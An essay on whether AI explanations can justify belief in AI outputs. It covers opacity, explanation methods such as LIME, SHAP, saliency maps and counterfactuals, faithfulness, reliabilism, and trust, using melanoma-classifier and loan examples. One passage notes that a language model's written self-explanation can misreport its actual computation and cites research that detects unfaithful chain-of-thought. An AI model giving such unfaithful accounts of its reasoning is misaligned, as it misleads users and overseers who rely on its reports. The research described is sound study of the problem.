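# What AI explanations are for, and whether they can justify belief in AI outputs

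## AI explanations, opacity and justified belief

An AI explanation is information that tells a person why an AI system produced an output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) lists several purposes for such explanations, including complying with legislation, debugging a system, learning from it and strengthening the trust of the people it affects. Many users also hope for a reason to believe that the output is correct. Whether explanations provide one is partly a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and partly a question for experiments.

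A dermatologist might photograph a mole on a patient's back and give the image to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, which returns the label "malignant" with an explanation. The dermatologist is the user, the person who must decide whether to believe the output or act on it, and the patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) gave dermatologists a system of this kind, which displays a diagnosis with a highlighted region and a short text. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 86.5% on the developers' own test images and 76.9% on an external set.

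The case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the lesion is malignant, which a pathologist can settle by examining a biopsy. The second is whether the doctor is justified in believing that it is malignant, which depends on what supports her belief when she forms it, before a biopsy. The third is whether the clinic should use the classifier at all, which depends on error rates, cost, consent, the alternatives and who is harmed by the errors.

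A careful doctor with excellent evidence that a lesion is malignant can still be wrong, while a doctor who believes every alarming label from any phone app will sometimes be right by luck. A clinic can also be right to act on outputs that nobody should believe outright. A one-in-ten chance of melanoma is a good reason to take a biopsy, even though it is a poor reason to believe that the patient has cancer. Conversely, a clinic may be wrong to adopt a classifier that is accurate about most patients, because it fails the rest. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, tested five dermatology systems on images that included diverse skin tones and rare diseases, and found that none performed satisfactorily.

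The word "trust" tends to blur these distinctions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction, which means relying on it enough to act, from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Even trust in a single prediction, so defined, concerns action, and the biopsy example shows that it can be sensible to act on a prediction that it would not be sensible to believe.

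### Opacity

The doctor needs an explanation because the classifier is opaque to her. She sees the photograph go in and the label come out, but she cannot follow the steps in between. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes two definitions of opacity. Paul Humphreys (2009) counts a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) count it as opaque if the person has no access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of the justification. Both definitions are relative to a person, so a system may be opaque to a patient and transparent to an engineer. Müller therefore grades opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is shallow when, for example, the maker of a skin app could find out how the app reached its label but does not tell the patient. It is standard, or "black box", when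 the engineers do not know either, and deep when no analyst could possibly know.

Publishing a neural network's internals removes only shallow opacity. The network computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers, including its weights, which are set by training. If the manufacturer gave the doctor every weight, she could check any single multiplication. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, identifies two obstacles that would remain: there are far too many calculations to follow, with up to a trillion parameters in some models, and the individual calculations have no easily understandable meaning. For example, no weight is labelled "irregular border". Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, describe a trade-off. The whole model and its training data might amount to a complete explanation, but no person could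 comprehend it, and any explanation that a person can understand has to leave things out and is only approximately correct.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor weighing a diagnosis from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. They argue that a mathematical description of the model's computation is correct but applies equally whether the diagnosis is accurate or ludicrous, and whether the model used a robust procedure or a fragile shortcut. The doctor has to tell these cases apart, and the description would not help her do so even if she had unlimited patience to study it. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she must ask what the model has understood. Describing software as understanding things is contested, but their point about the mathematics does not depend on it.

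### What the doctor might see beside the label

A usable explanation includes only some of the facts about how an output was produced, and the main kinds of explanation include different facts. Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of patches to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and the weights are the explanation. The dermatologist might see the patch at the mole's lower left edge marked as the strongest evidence for "malignant". Because the explanation can contain only patches, it can't reveal every rule a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example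 of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a rule that no selection of patches would reveal. LIME would also fail to reveal that a skin classifier was responding to the overall tint of a photograph.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, starts from the output that the model would give on average if it had no information about this input, adds the features one at a time, and notes how far the expected output moves at each step. Because the size of a step depends on which features came before it, SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all possible orderings. The results are Shapley values, a concept from game theory, and together with the starting value they sum to the output:

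f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is the starting value and each of the other φ values belongs to one feature. In an invented example, the starting value is 0.20 and the output is 0.80, and the difference breaks down into +0.45 for the mole's edge, +0.20 for its centre and −0.05 for the skin around it. Exact values are hard to compute, so practical versions of SHAP approximate them.

A saliency map is a feature attribution whose features are single pixels. The method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses one backward pass through the network to compute the derivative of the "malignant" score with respect to each pixel, which is how steeply the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large derivatives appear bright. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found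 explanations in the form of images in 17 of 26 papers on skin cancer, most often produced with Grad-CAM, a related gradient technique.

The map might be brightest over the lesion's lower left border. If the doctor finds an irregular border there, she will assume that the classifier responded to it, but the map shows only where the influential pixels lie, not why they mattered. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this the interpretability gap and warn that it invites confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous evidence as support for what one already expects. The bright area may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which the map does not separate from the skin beneath.

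A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally as small as possible, that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. For the mole, the explanation might be that the model would have labelled it "benign" if its pigment had been lighter and more even.

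DeGrave and colleagues trained generative models, networks that produce images, to alter photographs realistically until the classifier's output switched, because a photograph has no pigment value that can be edited directly. Two dermatologists then recorded how the "benign" and "malignant" versions differed. Darker pigmentation was the most frequent difference for all five systems, which agrees with medical practice, but other differences did not agree with it. According to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), the University of Washington's account of the audit, pink skin around the lesion and the presence of hair also influenced one or more of the classifiers. Mattioli and colleagues note that arbitrarily many counterfactuals are available for the same output, so anyone who offers only one has made a choice among them.

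An explanation by similar past cases shows the doctor the training photographs closest to her own, with their diagnoses. The trained model measures how close the photographs are, as Mittelstadt and colleagues describe. The doctor might see five dark moles, four of them melanomas. She can see that they resemble her patient's mole, but the model may have matched the photographs on something else, such as the camera or the lighting.

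A language model that accepts images can write a self-explanation, its own account of why it gave an answer. For example, it might write that the lesion is asymmetrical, has an irregular border and contains several shades of brown. This explanation uses the doctor's vocabulary and reads like a colleague's note, but it can misreport the model's computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing written reasoning with internal activity.

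Researchers describe that internal activity by circuit tracing. A circuit, as *ADAG* (2026) uses the term, is the part of a model's computation that is relevant to a particular output. The researchers build a replacement model, an approximate copy whose internal signals separate into many features that a person may be able to name. They then draw a graph from the input through the active features to the output. The weight of each link is the activation of the source feature multiplied by its influence on the next feature. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images, where tracing a simple question about a picture takes about 20 minutes on one specialised processor.

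For the lesion, the graph might contain a feature for uneven pigment and another for blue ink, both contributing to the output "malignant". Queloz and Beckmann read the evidence as showing that a language model's outputs come from several parallel mechanisms acting together, some more reliable than others, so a sound procedure and a shortcut can contribute to the same diagnosis.

### Faithfulness

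Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model in fact computed. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for a local version of it, agreement with the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of the input, and they measure the shortfall by

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

For each altered photograph z, LIME squares the difference between the classifier's output f(z) and the simple model's output g(z), then weights the result by π(z), the closeness of z to the original. A low total across these photographs means that the explanation fits this mole and its near variants, but it may not fit the next patient's mole. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that most such methods are at best reliable locally and misleading about the model as a whole. Even when the outputs match, the simple model may not reach them the way the classifier does, since two different computations can give the same outputs on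 every altered photograph that LIME sampled.

Some explanations are faithful but incomplete. Buijsman observes that heat maps and counterfactuals correctly represent part of an algorithm's behaviour, and attributes their weakness to what they omit.

A faithful explanation identifies what drove the classifier's output, which may have no bearing on whether the lesion is cancerous. If pen ink drove the output, a faithful explanation has to include the ink, even though the ink doesn't make the mole any more or less likely to be cancerous. An unfaithful explanation may still list real signs of melanoma that are visible in the photograph. Wachter and colleagues make this distinction by treating a counterfactual as a statement about what a belief depends on, which need not reflect reality. Their example is someone who believes a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn.

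### Justification, reliability and defeaters

A traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. Philosophers have long disputed whether those three conditions are enough, but the analysis shows the role of justification, which a lucky guess lacks. Epistemic justification makes a belief reasonable to hold as true. It differs from the moral or practical justification for an action, such as the biopsy, or a policy, such as buying the classifier. Epistemic justification comes in degrees, and on most accounts a justified belief can be false.

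Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, so that she could find it by reflecting on her experience, memories and reasons. Externalists hold that facts she can't access may also justify her belief. For example, a colleague might hand the dermatologist an unmarked device that is in fact extremely accurate. If she photographs the mole and believes the device's label, knowing nothing about its maker or record, an externalist may count her belief as justified. An internalist will object that, for all she can tell, the labels might be random.

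In a different case, she has read a sound validation study of a well-known classifier, but overnight a faulty update has ruined the copy on her machine without any visible sign. An internalist can say she is justified in believing its output this morning, because her reasons are as good as they were yesterday. An externalist who considers only the accuracy of her copy will say she is not.

Internalism does not by itself require an explanation of the output. The doctor has access to the validation study and can cite it as a reason for her belief, even though it doesn't explain why the classifier labelled this particular mole as it did. Whether she also needs a reason specific to this mole is a separate dispute.

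Reliabilism is the best-known form of externalism. In the simple version that Buijsman sets out, a belief is justified if it came from a sufficiently reliable process, meaning one that mostly yields true beliefs. The believer's own reasons matter little. Juan Durán has adapted the idea to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. If reliabilism is right, the doctor can be justified in believing the AI's output even if the system is opaque.

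Applying it to the lesion requires care about which process we are assessing. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a classifier that was approved in Europe as a medical device. The test used 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas. On unmarked skin, the classifier identified 95.7% of the melanomas and correctly classified 84.1% of the harmless moles as benign. A doctor who believed every "malignant" result would have been right 22 times out of 39, while one who believed every "benign" result would have been right 90 times out of 91. On this sample, the classifier was therefore a reliable source of the belief that a lesion was benign, but a poor source of the belief that it was malignant.

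A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Some defeaters count directly against the belief, as a biopsy report of healthy tissue would. Others undermine the evidence for the belief without showing that it is false. The same 2019 experiment provides an example of this second kind. The researchers also photographed the lesions with violet surgical pen marks on the skin. On those images, the classifier caught every melanoma but cleared only 45.8% of the harmless moles, giving 23 true alarms and 58 false ones. Heat maps associated the extra false alarms with the ink. If a dermatologist believes a "malignant" output, then learns of this result and notices pen marks in her photograph, she loses much of her support for the belief without gaining evidence that the mole is harmless.

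Internalists can easily explain the loss, because the doctor is aware of the information that causes it. Simple reliabilism has more trouble when the information is misleading. A doctor who ignores a credible but false warning about an accurate classifier still forms her belief by a reliable process, yet it seems unreasonable for her to keep it. Many reliabilists therefore add a condition that the believer has no undefeated defeater, which gives her own perspective some weight again. A defeater is defeated when further information cancels it. When the researchers cropped the marked photographs down to the lesion, the classifier correctly classified 97.2% of the harmless moles and still detected every melanoma. A doctor who learns that her clinic crops its photographs in this way can set aside the worry about pen marks.

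## Understanding and trust as the purpose of explanations

Neither internalism nor reliabilism by itself requires a doctor to have an explanation of an output before believing it. People who want explanations must therefore either say what else they are for or argue separately that belief depends on them. Some philosophers answer that an explanation should let people understand the system. A more common answer is that it should enable them to trust the system. Others deny that explanations have a single purpose, because people want different things from them.

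### Understanding in place of explanation

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should aim for understanding and give up on explanation in the traditional sense. Philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be factive, meaning that both the thing explained and the statements that explain it must be true. Without this condition, the discarded theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston would still count as an explanation of fire. To explain one output truthfully, researchers would need access to the causes inside the network that produced it, and Páez holds that they lack this access when the network is opaque. They can truthfully describe the network's general design, but a dermatologist can't learn from that description why the network labeled a particular mole "malignant".

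People can gain understanding from a representation that is partly false. An underground railway map distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but passengers can use it to understand the network as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though Newton's theory is strictly speaking false. Páez thinks that a simplified model of a neural network can give understanding in the same way if it fits the network closely enough, comes with a clear statement of where it fails, and is comprehensible to its intended user. Whether the user can comprehend it depends on what she already knows and how much time she has. Páez notes that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with a real experiment on how long people need to understand the simplified model.

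Understanding also requires more than being told a cause. Páez describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about the mechanism. This person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why, because they can't say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect temperatures. Answering such questions requires some grasp of how the atmosphere works, and Páez infers that understanding a single output likewise requires some grasp of the model that produced it. By this standard, a dermatologist who has read that the label was mainly due to the mole's border does not yet understand the label if she has no idea how the classifier would label a smaller mole or a darker photograph.

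Páez therefore rejects methods that only relate inputs to outputs, among which he counts LIME and saliency maps. He writes that relying on them amounts to trusting the system like an oracle. His main worry is dataset shift, in which the data a system processes in use differ from the data used to train and test it. A pattern that held in the old data may not hold in the new data, and a user who knows only how past inputs related to outputs cannot foresee this.

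Páez's claim that true explanations are out of reach is the weakest part of his case. A statement that a classifier would have labelled a paler mole "benign" can be true. Páez replies that such a statement is hypothetical and not an explanation, so the dispute is partly about what the word "explanation" means. He also wrote that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. Circuit tracing now attempts this, but it uses a replacement model that only approximates the original. That fits Páez's positive proposal, since researchers are learning about the network from a model that is not entirely true.

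### Rationalization or idealization

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) uses understanding to define the field's main terms. In his account, a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it. The explanation consists of information about the relevant causal patterns, and to grasp it is to accept it and be able to use it, for example to work out what change would have led to a different result. Fleisher presents this as one sufficient route to understanding and leaves room for others. His definitions follow from it:

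- A model is interpretable to a person if and only if she can understand it to a sufficient degree. "Transparent" has the same definition.
- A model is explainable to a person if and only if it comes with a method whose output puts her in a position to understand why the system made its decision.

These definitions, like those of opacity, are relative to a person. Publishing a classifier's source code, for example, doesn't make the classifier transparent to a patient who can't read code. The definitions also don't specify how much understanding is enough, which presumably depends on what the person needs it for.

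The main objection concerns methods such as LIME, which build a second, simpler model after the fact. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, trace it to Babic and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that such methods give doctors only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works. On this view the explanation is a rationalization, like a plausible reason that someone invents for a decision made on other grounds. Fleisher reconstructs the argument as follows:

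1. The explanatory model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, these explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If a simple model matched the network perfectly, he points out, nobody would need the network. He denies the third premise, because scientists learn a great deal from idealized models, which deliberately misrepresent the things they describe. One of his examples is the ideal gas law. A more accurate law, the van der Waals equation, is

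(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, T its temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. The number a reflects how strongly the molecules attract one another, and b the space they take up. Setting a and b to zero gives the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which treats molecules as if they had no size and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law come to understand something about gases.

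Fleisher names three ways an idealization can help. It can make the model simple enough to follow. It can also show which factors don't matter, as when a competent reader infers from the zeros in the gas law that the attraction between molecules makes no important difference under ordinary conditions. Finally, it can remove factors that do matter but hide the pattern of interest. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not, and biologists explain how this habit could evolve with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove the effects of chance and make the long-term benefit of returning favours easier to see.

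He finds the same three features in LIME. A weighted sum of image patches is far simpler than a neural network. The greyed-out patches have a weight of zero, which marks them as unimportant. And LIME focuses on the effects of small changes to the photograph and leaves out those of large ones, a narrow focus that is often what the user wants.

Knoks and Raleigh lean towards Fleisher's side, but they identify a gap in the comparison. Physicists choose what to leave out of the gas law, and they know at which pressures and temperatures the omission starts to matter. Someone who simplifies a neural network doesn't know how it transforms its input, so they can't tell which omissions are harmless. In LIME, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues keep explanations short by limiting how many patches can have a nonzero weight. A grey patch, which has zero weight, may have made no difference, or it may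 have been the next to be included when the limit was reached.

Fleisher replies that scientists also know the climate and subatomic particles only through models, and that they judge those models by how well they fit the evidence and predict new results. He concedes that explanation methods often do poorly by these standards. LIME and SHAP, for instance, may disagree about which features mattered most for the same output. His reply therefore shows that an unfaithful explanation can give real understanding, but not that any particular explanation does. *Put it to the Test* (2025) concludes that explanations can contribute to genuine scientific understanding when they are part of a research process, and that researchers should make them testable. For example, if a heat map highlights the lower border of a mole, a researcher can retouch the border and run the classifier again.

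Even an explanation that passes such tests helps the doctor understand the classifier, not the mole. So if the purpose of an explanation is understanding, it can succeed completely even when the classifier's output is wrong.

### Trust

*What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, states the more common view: "Trust is built on understanding." Many writers go further and say that people cannot properly trust an AI system without an explanation. Páez doubts that the connection is so simple. Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and two doctors with the same accuracy figures and the same explanation may decide differently because one is more averse to risk. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Testlin, 2025) suggests that trust may even have to come first, because explanation is sometimes impossible.

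Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the common view that trust in AI requires explanations conflates several kinds of trust. Some kinds plausibly do require an explanation, but the only kinds appropriate for AI do not.

Baron explained the argument in an interview for ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), starting from reliance, which is weaker than trust. People rely on a ladder when they climb it without thinking much about whether it will collapse. Whether a doctor should rely on a diagnostic system depends on how accurate it is and whether it stays accurate across different patients and countries. Researchers can measure both by comparing its outputs with the diseases patients turn out to have, without examining how the system works inside. He thinks the system doesn't even have to be explainable in principle. Suppose someone finds an alien device in a field,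 and over a long period it proves very good at suggesting recipes they like. It seems perfectly reasonable to keep using it, even though nobody could ever explain how it works.

Moderate kinds of trust add something to reliance. One adds an unquestioning attitude, so that the user stops asking whether to use the system. People often adopt this attitude for practical reasons, because constant doubt would get in the way of using the system, and Baron holds that a good track record is enough to make it reasonable. Another kind adds discretionary authority, where the user hands a decision over to the system, much as a client gives a lawyer power of attorney. The user expects the system to work as its makers said it would, and the makers are to blame if it fails.

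Strong kinds of trust involve goodwill or moral commitment. Someone who trusts a friend to look after a cat may expect the friend to take the task seriously out of goodwill. This is reasonable only if she understands why the friend acts as he does, so such trust plausibly requires an explanation, in a broad sense. But Baron thinks it is a mistake to expect goodwill from AI systems, because those in general use lack the kind of mind goodwill requires. One could add that a heat map contains nothing about motives, so it couldn't support such an expectation anyway.

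The argument is persuasive, but its conclusion is only that explanations are not necessary. Baron himself says that they make it easier to rely on a system, and that a society may have moral reasons to prefer systems it can understand. He also accepts that strong trust in the people who design and deploy AI can be appropriate. The dispute is then about what those people must be able to explain. In science, Koskinen argues, someone must be able to describe, on request, the basis of a system's classifications and the criteria for individual ones. Peters (2024) disagrees in *Living with Uncertainty*, arguing that researchers can take appropriate responsibility for a system that is opaque to them.

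Ning Fan objected to Baron directly in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's summary in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have good evidence from past cases about future ones, while Fan holds that the opacity of such systems makes them unfit to be trusted. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

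It is hard to accept that opacity alone disqualifies a system, because it would then disqualify the recipe device too, however many good dinners it had produced. Opacity is more troubling when the inductive evidence for a system's accuracy is weak. Knoks and Raleigh ask when a record of accuracy is enough, and suggest that the answer depends on how much the inputs vary. A system that sees only standardized scans of one organ is unlikely to encounter very unfamiliar cases, while one that takes more varied inputs may encounter cases for which its record is no guide. A classifier's success on cropped clinical photographs is good evidence that it will classify the next such photograph correctly, but weaker evidence about a picture that a patient takes at home under a yellow lamp. An explanation might help the doctor judge whether the record applies to the home photograph, but a new test on home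 photographs, if someone could run it, would do so more directly.

### Trust as reliance without monitoring

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) defines trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, which is close to the unquestioning attitude. Monitoring includes everything a user does to check an output, such as discussing it with a colleague. In the best form of trust, the user also justifiably believes that the system is trustworthy, the system's actual trustworthiness causes this belief, and the belief causes her to check less.

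Ferrario and Loi describe several doctors to show that a person can meet some of these conditions without meeting them all. One doctor rarely checks a system because she has used it many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its design with the engineers. She meets all the conditions. Another also rarely checks, but only because colleagues praised the system or its interface is easy to use, so his trust is not justified. A third has good reason to think the system trustworthy under supervision, but she does not rely on it without monitoring because she keeps checking it for obvious errors.

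An explanation would increase a user's trust in this sense only if it supported her belief that the system is reliable and thereby justified less checking. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations do neither. Tests establish how reliable a system is without explanations. Engineers may use explanations to find and repair a fault before release, but the improved system's performance in new tests, not the explanations, then justifies trust. A doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether an output is an error is monitoring the system, which is the opposite of trusting it.

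A patient, by contrast, has to trust the doctor and the AI system together, which Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a classifier about a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it, because on average it is more accurate than doctors with his experience. An explanation then shows him that the most influential pixels lie far from the lesion. He concludes that they probably have nothing to do with the disease and follows his own judgment. If explanations regularly help doctors catch such errors, the dyad is more reliable and the patient has more reason to trust it. Ferrario and Loi accept the paradoxical result that the public can trust AI only if it can trust users not to trust AI completely.

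Much of the negative conclusion follows from defining trust as the absence of checking, since using a tool for checking then can't express trust. The claim that explanations are never good evidence of a system's reliability is more substantial, but the argument for it seems to treat similar cases differently. Ferrario and Loi allow explainability to serve as a proxy for the reliability of the doctor-system dyad, because large amounts of test data about particular doctors using particular systems are hard to obtain. Test data about a classifier can also be scarce, for instance on a rare kind of melanoma. If an explanation can stand in for missing data in one case, it is not obvious why it can't in the other. Ferrario and Loi could fairly answer that an explanation is a poor substitute for test data, and that a doctor should prefer an unexplained system with a long and varied record to an explained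 one that its makers tested on a small sample.

The positive conclusion depends on how accurate doctors are when they use explanations. The dermatologist in the example has an easy case because the influential pixels are far from the lesion. If they had covered its border, he might have abandoned a correct diagnosis and accepted the classifier's mistake. Ferrario and Loi say that their account rests on a priori considerations, and they call for measurements of doctors' accuracy.

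### Different explanations for different people

The patient and the doctor in this example need different things, and some philosophers take that as the main lesson. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that the word "explanation" covers several kinds of information that should be judged by different standards. He starts from the idea that a cause is something one can manipulate to change an effect, so a good explanation identifies where someone could intervene. He then sorts explanations by whether they concern the model's mechanism or its social setting, and whether they concern a particular case or the general pattern. The table shows the four resulting kinds, with invented examples for the mole classifier.

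| Kind of explanation | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The mechanism behind a particular output | The patches that raised the "malignant" score |
| Expectation | The model's behaviour in general | A guarantee that a slight change in brightness never switches the label |
| Explication | A particular output, in terms that its recipient understands | A screen on which the doctor can alter the mole and watch the label change |
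| Role | The model's place in its social setting | A rule that a dermatologist reviews every "benign" label |

None of these can replace the others. Yao gives the example of a wrong prescription. Learning that a qualified doctor wrote it shows that she was entitled to prescribe, but not whether she made an error of judgment or used a faulty instrument. The kinds do depend on one another, however. An explication that is clear to the recipient is worthless if it misdescribes the mechanism, so it needs an accurate diagnostic explanation behind it. Yao recommends calling most current methods "diagnostics", by analogy with an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder's data are only the start of a crash investigation, which also has to examine the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations. He says his scheme is neither complete nor the only one possible.

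Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives pluralism a basis in epistemology. His principle is that a person with an epistemic end, such as having only true beliefs, ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. In his example, Anne believes that a bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low, when the real reason is that her application contained transposed digits. If she wants only true beliefs, she ought to adopt whatever means would lead her to correct this one. For AI, the principle implies that the right method of explanation depends on what is to be explained, to whom and why. LIME gives a system's users explanations of its predictions within a limited region of the data, whereas counterfactuals show people affected by the system how its inputs relate to its outputs. Buchholz concludes that researchers disagree about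 methods because they pursue different ends.

Explanations can serve many purposes. Drawing on earlier work, Yao reports that developers want to verify and improve a system, affected people want fairness, companies that deploy it want acceptance and legal compliance, and regulators want accountability. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that the context matters as well as the person, which the European AI Act reflects by basing its requirements on risk. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, reduces the purposes to warranted trust for the people who receive decisions and autonomy for the people who make them. A single explanation might still serve people with different needs. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) considers a layered explanation from which each recipient would take the relevant part. The first layer would be tied to the model's internal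 states, so that the explanation is not merely a rationalization.

Pluralism explains why researchers who talk about "explainability" so often misunderstand one another. But Durán, whose criticism Knoks and Raleigh endorse, objects that people confuse what an explanation is with how to give one to a particular audience. A doctor and a patient may need different words and amounts of detail, but it doesn't follow that what counts as a genuine explanation changes with the listener. Yao can partly answer this objection, because he requires an explication to match the model's mechanism whoever receives it.

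A second difficulty is that different parties' ends conflict. A company that wants acceptance benefits from an explanation that makes doctors follow the classifier more often, even when it is wrong, while a patient benefits more from one that makes doctors overrule the classifier when it is wrong. Each party can use Buchholz's principle to choose the means to its own end, but not to settle whose end should prevail. Someone has to decide that on other grounds, such as the harm a missed melanoma does.

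Pluralism also leaves open whether an explanation furthers a given end at all. Buchholz's condition implies that a method that does not further an end is the wrong means to it, however well it serves other ends. The dermatologist wants to believe the label "malignant" when it is correct and to doubt it when it is not. Yao advises users who want to calibrate their trust to ask for explications of the output together with expectation-explanations of the model's general behaviour. The expectation-explanations overlap with what Baron, Ferrario and Loi recommend, which is evidence about how well the system performs. Pluralism gives no reason to think that an explication of the single output would add anything to that evidence.

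## Explanations for people affected by a decision

A person affected by a decision usually needs an explanation for a different reason than the dermatologist does. Someone who has been refused a loan, for example, wants to know what she can do about it. She doesn't have to decide whether to believe the bank's model, because the bank has already acted on its output.

Suppose that Elena, an engineer, applies for a loan of €10,000 and the bank's software refuses her automatically. A real model may be too complicated to follow, but a simple invented one is enough to compare the explanations she might receive. It scores applicants by the formula

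score = 2I + 4Y − 4D

Here I is yearly income in thousands of euros, Y is years in the current job and D is monthly debt repayments in hundreds of euros. The bank lends to anyone with at least 52 points. Its record for Elena lists an income of €30,000, one year in her job and repayments of €500 a month, so she has 60 + 4 − 20 = 44 points. Elena doesn't know the formula, the threshold, her score or what is in the bank's record.

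### Recourse and contestation

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two things Elena might want. One is recourse, which is guidance on how to get a different result next time. The other is to contest the refusal, which requires information that gives her grounds to demand that the bank revoke it. They use "revoke" broadly, to include reviewing the decision, correcting it or running it again. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove the refusal was wrong.

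For recourse, the bank might offer a counterfactual explanation, telling Elena that she would have received the loan with an income of €34,000. That is true, since the extra €4,000 brings her to exactly 52 points, but it may be bad advice. If she reaches €34,000 by changing employers, her years in the job fall to zero and her score is 48, so she would need the new job to pay €36,000. Huang and Grote attribute this criticism to Karimi and colleagues, who pointed out in 2021 that counterfactuals often ignore how one feature affects another. Karimi and colleagues would have the bank recommend actions instead, using a causal model to work out each action's side effects. Even then, the advice is good only if the bank still uses the same formula when Elena reapplies.

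A single counterfactual is unlikely to serve both recourse and contestation. Recourse assumes that Elena accepts the refusal as sound and that the bank is willing to help her do better. Contestation is adversarial, because she suspects a mistake that the bank may prefer her not to find. Recourse also requires features that she can change, while the features a lender must not use are mostly ones she can't easily change, such as her age or ethnicity.

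### The case for a right to explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether the bank owes Elena an explanation. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to one. Vredenburgh treats a right as a constraint on decision-makers that must meet three conditions: it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, it is necessary for protecting that interest, and the burden it imposes is tolerable.

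The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy", the abilities to have a say in the rules, adapt one's behaviour to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh holds that this interest is weighty wherever institutions are hierarchical and people can't realistically avoid them. Elena could go to another bank, but if she needs credit she can't avoid lenders altogether.

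The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind state the rule behind the decision, the reasons for the rule, and general facts about what leads people to repay their loans. They are not counterfactuals about Elena's application. The bank might say that it favours applicants who have been in their jobs for a long time because people who have recently changed jobs lose their income more often.

The reasons matter because most people can't recognise unfairness from the evidence alone. Vredenburgh's example is Kyle Behm, whom several employers turned down for low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Someone with the same evidence and no lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing.

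The cost condition is the hardest to meet. A simple explanation may leave out what Elena needs, a detailed one may be too hard for her to understand, and one written for her personally would be expensive. Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people only a high-level description of the rules and free help from experts in using it, much as caseworkers help people who claim welfare benefits.

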